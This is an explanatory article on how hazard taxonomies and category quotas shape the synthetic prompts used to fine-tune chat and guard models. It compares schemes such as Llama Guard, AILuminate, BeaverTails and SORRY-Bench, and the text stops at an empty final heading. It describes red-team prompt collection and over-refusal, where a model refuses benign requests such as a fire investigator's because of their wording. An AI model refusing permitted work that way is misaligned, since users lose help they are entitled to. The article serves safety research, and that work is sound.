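# How harm categories shape the synthetic prompts used in safety fine-tuning

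## What a hazard taxonomy does in a safety-data pipeline

Safety fine-tuning is the part of a language model's training that deals with requests that could lead to harm. A model first learns from a huge body of text, much of it from the web, and can then continue almost any text, including a plan for a burglary. Fine-tuning is a second, much smaller round of training on examples the developer has picked. *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (Longpre, Biderman and colleagues, 2024), a survey of tools for model builders, describes the general aim of fine-tuning as a more usable model with fewer potential harms.

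For safety fine-tuning, a developer needs thousands of example requests covering every kind of harm the model should recognise. A hazard taxonomy lists and defines these kinds of harm as categories, such as fraud, self-harm or weapons, often divided into subcategories, with the lowest level called leaves. In early datasets, such lists served mainly to sort existing requests. Many developers now give the list to another language model, the generator, as a description of what to write, so the choice of categories largely determines which requests the model is trained on.

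### What the training examples look like

A training example for a chat model pairs a request with the response the developer wants. Some requests are plainly unsafe. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a dataset from Peking University, gives a question about shoplifting with two answers. The Alpaca-7B model offered planning advice, but after safety training it replied that stealing from a grocery store is illegal. Developers can also use rankings of several responses instead of a single wanted response. Crowdworkers on that project ranked several answers to the same question, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and the training pushed the model towards the answers they preferred.

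Other requests are borderline. A fire investigator asking about arson uses many of the same words as an arsonist, but the model should help. A model that refuses has learned to respond to the wording rather than the intent, an error called over-refusal. To counter it, developers add benign counterparts to the training data, which are harmless prompts that share the topic and wording of a harmful one.

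A guard model is a classifier that runs alongside the chat model and labels requests or responses as safe or unsafe, often with a category. Its training examples differ from the chat model's because each one pairs a piece of conversation with a label, and no model answer is necessary if the guard classifies only requests. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), the paper on Meta's guard model, illustrates the task with a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America and an assistant who suggests stealing one from a zoo. The user's message should be labeled "safe" and the assistant's reply "unsafe", with the code for criminal planning.

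Having people write the requests is slow and expensive. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) had 324 crowdworkers try to make Anthropic's models behave badly and collected 38,961 attempts. About 50 workers made roughly 80% of the attempts, and some workers filled in the same insult template repeatedly. The dataset contains no requests for malicious code, although the models were trained partly on Python. A developer who wants code-related attacks, or a harmless counterpart to each harmful request, would have to commission them from people separately, but a generator can write them on demand.

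In a survey current to March 2024, Longpre and colleagues described fine-tuning data as predominantly synthetic and listed this as a fault because synthetic data are often unrealistic. Developers of synthetic data partly agree. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), Astroware AI's technical report on its own guard model, warns that generated prompts tend to be too clean and explicit, so a classifier may learn the generator's style along with the policy.

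### Labelling prompts and specifying them

Developers can use a hazard taxonomy to label existing prompts or to specify new ones.

The original Llama Guard data was made by labelling existing prompts. Inan and colleagues took only the first human message from each conversation in Anthropic's red-team data and had one of Meta's internal Llama models write a mix of cooperating and refusing responses. Meta's in-house red team then assigned the categories, producing 13,997 annotated pairs. The six harm categories played no part in what the crowdworkers had written, so the counts are uneven, with 3,915 prompts under criminal planning and 89 under suicide and self-harm.

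BeaverTails was built in much the same way. Ji and colleagues took a selection from more than 28,000 existing red-team questions, generated several answers to each with Alpaca-7B, and paid over 70 crowdworkers to check every question-answer pair against 14 harm categories. The questions came from Anthropic's collection and from Safety-Prompts, a Chinese collection that contains both human-written and machine-written material. Ji and colleagues do not say which part of Safety-Prompts they used.

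That Chinese collection is an early case of the other job. In *Safety Assessment of Chinese Large Language Models*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked crowdworkers to choose a category and then write a prompt for it, with double pay if the prompt drew an unsafe answer. The researchers judged the results good "but costly", so they gave GPT-3.5-turbo three human-written prompts at a time from one category and had it write more. When a model writes the prompts, the developer can decide how big each category is. The human-written set ranged from 162 prompts for one type of attack to 1,070 for ethics and morality, while the synthetic set had 10,000 for each of seven ordinary scenarios and 5,000 for each of six attack types.

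Later pipelines go further and drop the human examples, or keep them only for style. In *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*, the paper on the games company Roblox's guard model, Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025) argue that borrowing prompts from older datasets limits diversity. They instead give the generator a policy document that lists and defines every category. This makes sense for Roblox, because its 25 categories include soliciting donations and directing users off the platform, and a general red-team collection probably contains few such requests. Like many real corpora, though, the final training set is a hybrid. It mixes these synthetic prompts with three public datasets, including BeaverTails, each of which keeps its original labels.

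A gap in the taxonomy affects labelling and generation differently. Reviewers labelling a sample of Ganguli and colleagues' transcripts had 20 topic tags to choose from, and "Other" was common. Those attacks were still in the data, so a better list could later categorise them. When a generator works from the list, a harm that no category covers may never become a prompt, and there will be no "Other" tag to show the omission. But labelling cannot supply examples for a category that nobody happened to write about. Ganguli and colleagues thought it might be worthwhile to combine open-ended collection with collection by taxonomy, and the case for doing so still looks good.

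### From category list to trained model

The order of the steps varies a little between developers, but a pipeline that generates from categories usually runs as follows.

A team first defines its own harm categories or adopts an existing list. *HaloGuard 1.0* defines them in a set of written policies, which it calls a constitution. Each of the 29 harmful-content policies describes the prohibited behaviour and related legitimate uses, such as journalism or defensive security work. *AprielGuard* (2025), which describes a guard model trained entirely on synthetic data, adopts 16 categories from an existing dataset called SALAD, after weighing breadth, conciseness and the availability of benchmarks. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) states that its taxonomy encodes one deployment policy and makes no claim about harm in general.

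*HaloGuard 1.0* divides its 29 harmful policies into 380 categories and 2,416 subcategories, and the generator works from the subcategories. Arson, for example, falls under violence, and the taxonomy lists fire investigation and fire-science education as the harmless topics most likely to be confused with it. Another 17 policies cover everyday benign subjects, bringing the total to 2,940 subcategories.

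The developer next sets a quota, the number or share of prompts planned for each class. *REINS* (2026) uses a simple quota for its test prompts, with 20 harmful prompts for every scenario, or 900 in all. The generator writes a safe counterpart alongside each harmful prompt.

The instruction that tells the generator to turn a category into text contains at least the category's name and definition. *Shieldstral* (2026) starts from a safe text and has a model rewrite it so that it falls under one category and stays out of a named neighbouring one. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) sends each risk definition to 74 open models and has them write risky and benign examples in pairs. *HaloGuard 1.0* adds a real prompt to the instruction as an example of tone and length, and the generator produces the harmful request and its harmless counterpart in a single call.

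Filtering removes unusable text, including refusals, empty or garbled outputs, and near-copies. It is easy to get wrong. During work on *HaloGuard 1.0*, a model asked to translate a prompt into Swahili refused in Swahili, and an English keyword filter let the refusal into the corpus under a harmless label.

Labels need a separate check because a fluent prompt may still belong to the wrong category or be harmless. A second model, the judge, usually does this. In *HaloGuard 1.0*, the judge compares each record with the written policy and rewrites prompts that have drifted from it, whereas a simpler pipeline would discard them.

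If the trained model has to produce or assess responses, the developer now adds them to the prompts. For a chat model, each response is a refusal or some safe form of help. A guard model that reads responses needs both good and bad examples. Nandwana and colleagues get theirs from three small models and add them before the label check, because their judges label the prompt and response together.

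The last stage is training. The taxonomy has already shaped the data by then, whether or not the model uses the categories. The guard in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* outputs only "safe" or "unsafe", and its developers use the categories to balance the corpus and break down the test results. Llama Guard takes the category list as part of its input and includes category codes in its output.

### How the steps combine

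One line of arithmetic captures most of this. It is a piece of bookkeeping and not a published result. Write x for a prompt and c for a category. The share of x in the final data is then

p(x) ∝ Σ_c q(c) · g(x | c) · a(x, c)

where the sum runs over all the categories. The first factor, q(c), is the quota, as a share of all the prompts the developer requests. The second, g(x | c), is the probability that the generator writes x when it receives the instruction for category c. The third, a(x, c), is the probability that x survives, meaning that the generator does not refuse to write it and that the filters and label checks let it through. The sign ∝ means "proportional to": to get actual shares, divide by the total over all prompts.

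A made-up taxonomy has two categories, fraud and weapons, and a developer requests 500 prompts for each. To keep the table short, each category in this example contains only two kinds of prompt.

| Kind of prompt | Requests in its category | Generator's share, g | Survival, a | Prompts kept | Share of final data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud: phishing emails | 500 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 360 | 51% |
| Fraud: fake charities | 500 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 90 | 13% |
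| Weapons: illegal purchase | 500 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 200 | 29% |
| Weapons: home manufacture | 500 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 50 | 7% |

The plan was to split the data evenly between fraud and weapons, but 64% of it is fraud and 36% is weapons. Phishing alone makes up more than half of the data.

Each factor affects these numbers differently. If the developer doubles the quota for weapons, both weapons rows double, but there are still four prompts about buying a gun for every one about making one, because q applies to the whole category. The imbalance within fraud comes from g. Given the instruction "fraud", the generator mostly produced phishing prompts, so the developer has to change the generator's input, for example by giving fake charities their own instruction. The shortage of manufacture prompts comes from a. The instruction led to manufacture half the time, as often as to purchase, but most of those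 attempts ended in a refusal or a rejected prompt. Using several generators may help with the refusals. The system in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026), a guard model that its developers keep retraining in production, uses three, partly because a single one refuses certain generation requests.

The sum over categories matters when categories overlap. Either the fraud instruction or the weapons instruction could produce a request for a fake advertisement for a gun the seller doesn't own, and that request's share of the data is the sum of both contributions. A label check could accept the request as fraud but reject it as a weapons prompt, so its chance of being kept, *a*, depends on the category as well as the prompt.

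Real pipelines depart from the formula in a few ways. A judge that rewrites drifting prompts changes x instead of discarding it, so the judge counts as part of the generator. Removing near-copies makes a prompt's survival depend on what the corpus already holds, so the value of a falls as prompts of a popular kind accumulate. Some developers also request more prompts for classes that came up short, which amounts to changing q after the fact.

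Some of these three factors are also easier to observe than others. A developer sets *q* directly and can write it down. Learning about *g* requires reading or measuring a sample of the generator's output. Estimating *a* requires a record of rejected prompts, which is a good reason to log them, as *HaloGuard 1.0* does. An outsider who sees only the final category counts can't tell whether a small category had a small quota or lost most of its prompts later in the pipeline.

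## The main category schemes and where they draw their lines

Developers can write their own category names and definitions for a generator or take them from a published scheme. Four published schemes cover much the same harms, but using them would result in quite different instructions for a generator.

Two of the main schemes belong to hand-labelled datasets. Inan and colleagues defined six categories for the first Llama Guard, and Ji and colleagues defined 14 for BeaverTails. The other two belong to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test prompts for comparing models. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) set out 13 hazard categories for MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academic researchers. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) cut the list to 12 for the consortium's first full benchmark. *SORRY-BENCH* (Xie,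 Qi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models refuse unsafe requests. Its scheme had 45 classes at first and has 44 in the revised paper.

| Scheme | Purpose | Classes and levels | Reason for including a class | Length of definition | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (2023) | Training a guard model | 6, one level | Developers commonly consider the risk | One or two sentences | Several labels possible; one residual class |
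| MLCommons v0.5 (2024) | Preliminary benchmark for chat models | 13, up to three levels | Internationally recognised crime, or heightened risk to society or individuals | A short explanation, exclusions, and rules for neighbouring classes | One class per prompt |
| AILuminate v1.0 (2025) | Full benchmark for chat models | 12, in three groups | Working-group consensus on a minimum standard | A few sentences on acceptable and unacceptable responses, often with examples | One class per prompt, but a response may violate several |
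| BeaverTails (2023) | Labelling question-answer pairs | 14, one level | Earlier research on harmful model output | One to three sentences, plus annotators' notes | Any number of labels |
| SORRY-Bench (2024) | Testing refusals | 44, in four domains | The topic occurs in earlier benchmarks | A name, often with a few examples | One class per prompt |

### What the lists are for

Inan and colleagues called their six categories a sample taxonomy. They saw no single standard to adopt, so they picked risks that developers commonly consider, without claiming to cover everything. A short list was enough for their purpose because Llama Guard takes the categories as part of its input, and a developer with other concerns can supply a different list. Someone who generates training data from the six categories doesn't have that option.

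MLCommons wanted a list of hazards that companies, researchers and regulators could all use. Over ten weeks, a small group of authors reviewed more than 25 existing taxonomies and interviewed 12 civil-society experts. Vidgen and colleagues gave priority to hazards that met at least one of three criteria. The activity had to be illegal by wide international agreement, pose a heightened risk to society (election misinformation, for example), or pose a heightened risk to individuals (such as the release of private information). They also refined the definitions by writing prompts for them. This is a sensible check for any list that may later be used to generate prompts, because a model probably can't write suitable prompts for a category if a person can't tell what to write for it.

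In AILuminate, Ghosh and colleagues sort hazards into physical, nonphysical and contextual groups. The first two groups are meant as a minimum for every model in every region. The contextual group contains only sexual content and specialized advice, and a company can leave out either one if it isn't a hazard in the company's product.

Ji and colleagues drew mainly on earlier research on harmful model output for their list of 14 categories. At first, annotators gave each question-answer pair a single safety judgment, but they and the researchers disagreed too often about what counted as harmless. Checking each pair against every category separately reduced this disagreement.

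SORRY-Bench deliberately includes topics that many developers permit, such as legal advice and political campaigning. Xie and colleagues wanted each developer to choose which classes to use. A developer who copies the whole list into a generation pipeline and trains the model to refuse every class has not made that selection.

The lists also classify different things. SORRY-Bench sorts requests. Llama Guard's definitions apply to statements by either the user or the model. BeaverTails annotators judge the question and answer together, so a dangerous question with a responsible answer counts as safe. MLCommons defines its hazards by the response, and its violent-crimes category covers responses that "enable, encourage, or endorse" such crimes. Because this definition describes a bad answer, a developer who pastes it into a generator's instructions must also ask for a request likely to elicit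 that answer.

### From six categories to fourteen

Later versions of Llama Guard follow MLCommons instead of the 2023 list. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 has 14 categories, according to Microsoft's catalogue entry *Llama Guard 3 8B*, and the smaller version has 13, according to Microsoft's *Llama-Guard-3-1B*. Llama Guard 4 came out in April 2025, according to NVIDIA's *llama guard 4 12b*. In August 2026, the site menu on Meta's developer documentation page *Llama Prompt Guard 2* listed no later version.

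Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* uses the 13 hazards of MLCommons v0.5 plus Code Interpreter Abuse, a category for models that can call tools. It therefore still has a separate category for elections, which AILuminate v1.0 moved into specialized advice. MLCommons has kept the 12 hazards of v1.0. Version 1.1 added French in February 2025, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025), and MLCommons still counted 12 categories on its website that November.

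The newer list is longer, but some topics no longer have their own category. In 2023, Llama Guard had one category for guns and illegal weapons and another for controlled substances. Llama Guard 4 has neither. AILuminate's definitions treat drug crimes and the illegal manufacture of firearms as examples of nonviolent crime, alongside fraud, theft, labor trafficking and hacking. Among weapons, only indiscriminate ones, such as nerve gas and nuclear bombs, have their own category. If a developer who requests equal numbers of prompts per category switched from the 2023 list to AILuminate's, controlled substances would go from a sixth of the harmful prompts to part of a twelfth, shared with five other kinds of crime.

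### How SORRY-Bench merged ten datasets

Xie and colleagues started from the categories of ten earlier safety benchmarks, which differed in breadth and coverage. Several had a broad class called something like "illegal activities", while another had narrow ones such as tax fraud and illegal drug use. Few covered legal advice or political campaigning.

They first pooled all the categories and split the vague ones. They replaced "illegal activities" with classes such as fraud and animal-related crimes, partly because the meaning of "illegal" varies with place and time. Hate speech can be a crime in Germany, for example, but the US Constitution often protects it. A separate "hate speech" class lets a developer decide whether its model should help with hate speech without first settling whose law applies.

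They then tested the new taxonomy by having GPT-4 assign every prompt from the ten old datasets to one of its classes or to "Others". Four authors read the prompts in "Others" and decided whether to add a class, split an existing one, or make some other change. They repeated the process until all four agreed that the taxonomy needed no further revision.

The 44 classes fall into four domains. Five concern hate speech and 19 concern help with crimes or torts (civil wrongs). Another 15 cover potentially inappropriate topics, on which developers' policies differ, such as advice on adult content. The last five cover advice that a model may not be qualified to give. Xie and colleagues defend this grouping by pointing out that most models refused nearly everything in the first two domains but varied much more in the third. That supports the borders between domains but has little bearing on whether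 the individual classes are right.

The review of "Others" is the best part of the method because it can expose failures in the taxonomy. However, it can only find harms already in one of the ten datasets. Xie and colleagues accept that the taxonomy may need regular revision as new risks appear.

The classes also vary a lot in breadth. Religious promotion and false advertising each have their own class, while a single class for illegal manufacturing and distribution covers drugs, bombs, guns, and biological and nuclear weapons. On this topic, the longest of the four lists is coarser than the six-category Llama Guard list, which separates drugs from weapons.

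### Requests that fit more than one category

Some requests belong under two headings, and each scheme deals with them differently.

For the 2023 Llama Guard, annotators could use the Criminal Planning category only when a statement fitted none of the other five. A plan for a violent attack, for example, goes under Violence & Hate, even though it is also a criminal plan. The rule doesn't settle conflicts among the other five categories, so the guard can list several category codes for one message. Criminal Planning still held 58% of the unsafe prompts, which suggests that the five specific categories fitted the data poorly.

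A residual class works well for sorting existing requests, because the annotator only needs somewhere to put them. It is much less useful for generating new ones, because "Any crime that does not fit the other categories" only describes what to leave out. The definition's only positive guidance is a short list of examples (arson, kidnapping and theft), so the generator will probably write mostly about those.

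BeaverTails annotators could give each question-answer pair as many category labels as applied. Ji and colleagues report a correlation of 0.408 between the hate-speech and discrimination labels. If each label applied to 10% of the pairs, this correlation would mean that a pair with one label had about a 47% chance of also having the other, compared with 10% if the labels were independent.

The categories for violence and for *non-violent* unethical behavior were also notably correlated, because the violence category covers incitement and detailed help with crimes, neither of which requires physical force. Annotators who read the definitions could use both labels consistently. A generator given only the two names would probably treat them as mutually exclusive.

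Overlap like this would probably cause the hate-speech and discrimination instructions in a generation pipeline to produce many similar requests, though it causes no problems in a labelled dataset.

MLCommons tried to prevent overlap altogether. Vidgen and colleagues wanted each prompt to fit exactly one category, so that the benchmark wouldn't count the same failure twice. They wrote rules for neighbouring categories:

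- Violence against oneself goes under suicide and self-harm.
- A sexual crime goes under sex-related crimes even if it involves physical violence, and under child sexual exploitation if the victim is under 18.
- Help with creating an indiscriminate weapon goes under that category, but encouragement to use one goes under violent crimes.

These rules are also useful to a generator, but they leave a gap, which Vidgen and colleagues acknowledge. Many requests about chemical or nuclear weapons involve terrorism, which belongs to violent crimes. To keep the categories apart, the team left terrorists out of the weapons prompts. The benchmark therefore covers terrorism and weapons of mass destruction separately but not in combination, which is arguably the case people worry about most. Some prompts, such as violent hate speech, still fitted two categories.

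A faceted scheme, in which a prompt can carry tags from several categories at once, was under consideration for later versions. AILuminate v1.0 still assigns each prompt to one hazard, but a response can violate the policy for a different hazard. For instance, a response to a hate prompt might violate the privacy policy. Annotators only have to decide whether the response violates any policy.

SORRY-Bench also places each prompt in one class, and its published list contains few rules for close cases. One rule puts a hacking request under malware code only when the user explicitly asks for code, and otherwise under general advice on system intrusion. Requests on the same topic can therefore fall into different classes, depending on the form of answer the user wants.

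### Three requests in four schemes

The table compares how the schemes classify three kinds of request: help with tax fraud, encouragement of animal cruelty, and legal advice that a model isn't licensed to give. It also shows how much of each topic appears in the scheme's own wording. The MLCommons entries are based on AILuminate v1.0.

| Scheme | Tax fraud | Cruelty to an animal | Unlicensed legal advice |
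|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (2023) | Criminal Planning; the examples are arson, kidnapping and theft | Violence & Hate, or Criminal Planning if "violence" means violence to people; no mention of animals | No category |
| AILuminate v1.0 | Nonviolent Crimes; fraud is an example, without mention of tax | Violent Crimes; animal abuse is an example | Specialized Advice; legal advice without a disclaimer |
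| BeaverTails | Financial Crime, Property Crime, Theft; fraud is in the definition, tax evasion only in the annotators' notes | Animal Abuse; a category of its own with a full definition | No category, though wrong advice may count as misinformation |
| SORRY-Bench | Financial Crimes; tax fraud is an example | Animal-Related Crimes; a name with no explanation | Legal Consulting Advice; a name with no explanation |

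The simplest prompt a developer could use is "Write user requests that belong to the following category", followed by the category's name and definition.

Neither the Llama Guard version of the instruction nor the AILuminate version mentions tax, though the generator may produce a tax prompt under either. The Llama Guard version covers miscellaneous crimes such as arson, kidnapping and theft. The AILuminate version covers six groups of nonviolent crime, with fraud, scams and money laundering as the financial examples. SORRY-Bench's list of financial crimes includes tax fraud, but it also includes tax avoidance, which is often legal, so the generator may well produce requests for ordinary tax planning and label them unsafe.

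The prompts a developer gets using BeaverTails depend on whether the generator instruction copies the published definition or the notes for annotators. The definition covers fraud, embezzlement, money laundering and bribery. The notes are longer and more concrete, and they add tax evasion, pyramid schemes and pickpocketing. They were written for labeling existing text, but they would probably make the better generator instruction.

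Of these schemes, BeaverTails makes it easiest to generate prompts about animal cruelty. Its definition includes physical abuse, neglect and anything else that causes an animal distress, and its annotators' notes exempt pest control. A generator could use that exemption to write benign counterparts. SORRY-Bench provides only the words "Animal-Related Crimes", so the generator has to decide whether to include neglect or poaching. Illegal wildlife trade is an example under the next class, environmental crimes. AILuminate mentions animal abuse as one example of violent crime, after a much longer list of crimes against people.

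That single mention is easily left out or overlooked. The software company Akka uses AILuminate as the main taxonomy in its testing tools, and Akka's *Hazard reference* shortens the violent-crimes category to "Physical harm to people, including terrorism." Nothing in that line would lead a generator to write prompts about animals. Failure First's *AILuminate Taxonomy Mapping Rationale*, a set of project notes on fitting other datasets to the scheme, puts animal abuse under nonviolent crimes because AILuminate has no specific category for it, but the full definition in Ghosh and colleagues puts it under violent crimes. Neither Akka's reference nor Failure First's notes have much authority, but both are typical of how people use a taxonomy outside the original paper, working from category names and short descriptions.

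The legal request is the most awkward of the three because there is usually nothing wrong with asking. AILuminate accepts a response about a legal problem if it includes a disclaimer and suggests seeing a professional, so the hazard is an answer without the disclaimer. A generator told to write "harmful requests" for this category could produce ordinary questions about leases or divorce, which a chat model should answer. It could also add criminal intent to make the questions look harmful, but they would then belong in another category.

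SORRY-Bench counts an answer on the same topic as fulfilling the request if it contains substantial help, with or without a disclaimer. An answer that AILuminate accepts therefore counts as a failure to refuse in SORRY-Bench, although Xie and colleagues let each developer decide whether models should refuse these requests. Most models they tested gave legal advice, and only Gemini-1.5-Flash consistently refused. A developer who takes the category from one scheme and the target behavior from the other will train the model on the wrong response.

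In BeaverTails, the closest category to legal advice is misinformation about ethics, laws and safety. It applies to false statements, so sound advice from an unqualified model would pass. The 2023 Llama Guard has no suitable category, so it should label both the question and the answer as safe. Llama Guard 4 does have a category for specialized advice.

### Topics without a name

If the instruction doesn't name a topic, the generator writes about it only by chance. How often it does so is part of g(x | c), the share of each kind of prompt x among those the generator writes for category c.

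Naming an offence in a category can greatly increase the number of prompts about it. Suppose a developer requests 100 prompts for AILuminate's nonviolent crimes, the generator divides them evenly among the six groups in the definition, and one financial prompt in 20 concerns tax. This is a rough calculation, and the batch size and the one-in-20 rate are invented. Tax fraud then makes up 1/6 × 1/20 = 1/120 of the output, or slightly less than one prompt in the batch. If the generator writes each prompt independently, the chance that none of the 100 concerns tax is (119/120)^100, or about 43%. SORRY-Bench's Financial Crimes class names tax fraud as one of its five examples, so 100 prompts spread evenly over those examples would include about 20 on tax fraud.

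Real generators don't spread their output evenly, so the actual numbers will differ. If a generator mostly produces prompts about a few familiar crimes, tax fraud could appear in far fewer than one prompt in 120. Examples in a definition may even make the imbalance worse by leading the generator to write more prompts like them and fewer about the rest of the category.

Raising the quota is wasteful. At the rate in the example, getting 20 tax prompts would take about 2,400 requests, whereas the alternative is to add two words, "tax fraud", to the instruction. For legal advice in the 2023 Llama Guard scheme, raising the quota would hardly help, because none of the six instructions calls for prompts about it.

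## Coarse and fine categories, and how deep the tree should go

Adding the words "tax fraud" to an instruction fixes one gap. To fix hundreds, a developer needs a finer taxonomy, in which every narrow topic is a leaf with its own instruction. Granularity is how narrow the leaves are, and depth is the number of levels above them, so a taxonomy can be deep without being fine.

### From a category to a list of instructions

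To generate prompts about fraud, a developer can first split the category into narrower topics, or leaves, such as fake charities, insurance fraud and romance scams. Each leaf needs a definition of what it covers and, ideally, what belongs to neighbouring leaves instead. A template combines the definition with the names of the leaf and its parent categories in an instruction that asks for, say, 20 prompts. A script sends each instruction to the generator separately and stores each prompt with the name of its leaf. Three leaves give 60 prompts, 20 of them about fake charities, whereas 60 prompts from a single instruction for "fraud" might include only one or two on that topic.

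When an instruction names only the category c, the generator determines the share of each topic t, written g(t | c) in the earlier formula. When t has its own instruction, the developer sets its share of the category's requests, q(t)/q(c), though refusals and filters still change the final share. The developer doesn't control the mix within a leaf of the tree, so the generator still determines which kinds of fake charity appear.

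### Four ways to divide a category

| Design | Top level | Middle level | Leaves | Who or what divided the categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 4 | none | 13 | Researchers, drawing on an earlier taxonomy |
| GUISE | 5 | 15 | 45 | A language model, followed by consolidation |
| SAGE-RT | 6 | 32 | 279 | A language model, starting from an existing taxonomy |
| HaloGuard 1.0, harmful policies | 29 | 380 | 2,416 | The developers' written policies |

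WildGuard, a guard model from the Allen Institute for AI and its partners, has the shortest list. *WILDGUARD* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) divides privacy, misinformation, harmful language and malicious uses into 13 subcategories. The training set includes 10,451 direct harmful prompts without responses, so an even split would put about 800 in each subcategory. A generator is unlikely to produce 800 very different prompts from a name and a definition alone. One simple remedy for a list this short is to write a few dozen specific topics under each subcategory by hand and put one in each instruction next to the definition. Those topics then serve as the leaves of the tree, even if the published taxonomy doesn't show them.

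A model can also write the topics. In *SAGE-RT*, Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2024) began with the 6 categories and 32 subcategories of ALERT, an existing safety benchmark. They found that ALERT left narrow topics in catch-all classes such as "sex-other", which give a generator very little information. So they gave Mistral, an open model, each subcategory with its parent category and asked it to produce mutually exclusive leaves. They report 279 leaves in the abstract and 320 in the introduction, or about nine or ten per subcategory.

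The expansion continues below the leaves. Mistral writes five instructions for each combination of leaf and text format, with formats including blogs, articles, book summaries and social media posts. A second model writes a text from each instruction, and Mistral extracts requests from these texts. The requests take nine forms, such as direct questions and coding tasks, and further rounds rewrite them to make them more varied. The texts are useful because they mention things that aren't in the taxonomy. An article about burglary, for example, would probably mention watching the house and selling the stolen goods, and either could become the subject of a request. Kumar and colleagues report more than 1,500 topics, or about five per leaf.

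Assuming a single round of extraction and no losses, their two formulas give a total close to the 51,000 prompts they report. Five instructions for each combination of format and leaf, with four formats and 279 leaves, make 5,580 texts, and nine requests per text make 50,220 prompts. Each extra leaf therefore adds 180 prompts.

GUISE, the test set in *REINS*, has far fewer leaves but detailed rules for creating them. Gemini-3.1-Pro divided each of five families of harm into three groups and each group into three scenarios. The rules require neighbouring classes to differ in why a request counts as harmful, so a different object or a rewording doesn't justify a new scenario. The model had to write inclusion and exclusion criteria for each class and also explain how each scenario differed from adjacent ones. It was supposed to merge classes with unstable borders and keep each scenario specific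 enough to use directly but broad enough to cover more than a few cases.

The finished taxonomy doesn't always follow these rules. Under race and ethnicity, the three scenarios are "Black", "Asian" and "Hispanic", which apply the same judgment to three different targets. One self-harm group has scenarios for medical or academic pretexts, false safety inquiries and fiction, which are ways of framing a request rather than kinds of self-harm. This may be partly because the rules favor fewer classes, but the design requires exactly three divisions each time. Reading the 45 names would be enough to find these problems, and it seems a worthwhile check on any list written by a model.

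*HaloGuard 1.0* has the finest taxonomy of the four. One of its arson subcategories, for instance, is the choice and use of accelerants. Each subcategory has a description, a list of harmless topics easily confused with it, and a list of words that harmful and legitimate requests share.

The harmful policies account for 2,416 of the 2,940 subcategories, but some of these cover harmless requests at the edge of each policy. *HaloGuard 1.0* doesn't give the overall split, but its published pilot version of the violence policy has 17 harmful subcategories and 15 harmless ones. If the same ratio held throughout, about 1,280 of the 2,416 would be harmful. The paper describes its taxonomy as more than two orders of magnitude finer than the 9 to 14 categories of earlier open guards. Counting only the harmful subcategories lowers the estimated factor to between 90 and 140.

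### Depth is not the number of leaves

GUISE, SAGE-RT and HaloGuard all have three levels, but they have 45, 279 and 2,416 leaves respectively because they branch differently at each level. GUISE always divides a class into three. HaloGuard averages 13 categories per harmful policy and six subcategories per category.

Trees of different depths can have the same number of leaves. Twelve categories with 14 subcategories each, and 14 leaves under each subcategory, make 2,352 leaves, and so do twelve categories with 196 leaves directly under each. If the leaves are the same and the generator's instruction contains only the leaf's name and definition, both trees produce the same data.

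The middle level mainly helps whoever writes the list. A person or model asked for 196 kinds of fraud at once will probably repeat some and forget others, but a list of 14 is short enough to check. The higher levels also clarify leaves with vague names. GUISE has a leaf called "Economy", which makes sense only as part of the region and nationality category under hate. If an instruction gives only the leaf name, the generator could write about almost anything.

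A tree also reduces the number of borders that need checking. The 2,416 leaves form about 2.9 million possible pairs, too many to write rules for. At six leaves per category, each category has only 15 pairs, so checking within HaloGuard's 380 harmful categories would take about 5,700 comparisons. But checking only within categories can miss overlaps between leaves on different branches. Phishing, for example, could belong under offensive cyber or under fraud and social engineering, which are separate policies in *HaloGuard 1.0*.

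More levels can't make up for a missing branch, because subdivision only adds detail to topics the tree already covers. The hate family in GUISE has groups for race and ethnicity, gender and profession, and region and nationality, but none for religion or disability. GUISE is deeper and finer than the flat list of 14 categories in BeaverTails, but it has no leaf for animal cruelty, which is one of those 14.

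### The argument that coverage depends on granularity

*HaloGuard 1.0* argues most explicitly for fine leaf categories. It claims that, in a synthetic pipeline, a coarse instruction produces a few typical prompts (mode collapse), while narrow subcategories make the generator cover the whole range of a harm. It concludes that "coverage completeness is bounded by taxonomy resolution".

It gives other reasons for fine leaves. One is that a harmful topic must be narrow to have a benign counterpart. The harmless version of "violence" is hard to define, but a question from a fire investigator is an obvious counterpart to a request about accelerants. Fine leaves should also make failures easier to locate, because the developer can see which subcategory a guard gets wrong.

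The case for fine leaves rests on reasoning, because none of the experiments in *HaloGuard 1.0* varies granularity alone. The report compares its guards with other developers' models, which differ in training data, base model and many other ways besides taxonomy. To test granularity directly, a developer would generate three equally large sets of prompts, from 12 categories, 279 leaves and 2,416 leaves, using the same generator, instruction template and filters. The developer would then train the same base model on each set and test all three resulting models on prompts from an outside source, including prompts on rare topics.

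A separate instruction does guarantee that the developer at least requests a topic, and the point about benign counterparts is convincing. But "bounded" is too strong, because a generator can write about a topic that no instruction names by chance, and a pipeline can bring in topics in other ways, as Kumar and colleagues do with their articles and blog posts.

*HaloGuard 1.0* also contains some evidence that fine-grained categories aren't enough. Its developers added handcrafted prompts aimed at failures "that the taxonomy traversal does not reach". One of the 29 harmful policies is a general catch-all, which has the same drawbacks for a generator as any other residual class.

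Small samples weaken the claim about locating failures. The evaluation split has 21,710 records, or about seven for each of the 2,940 subcategories if the spread is even. If the records were independent, a guard with a true error rate of 35% in a subcategory would still get all seven right about one time in 20, since 0.65⁷ ≈ 0.05. The evidence is weaker still because some of the seven may be translations or reformatted copies of the same prompt. The results for whole policies are much more informative because they rest on an average of about 470 records each.

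### What a budget of 30,000 prompts allows

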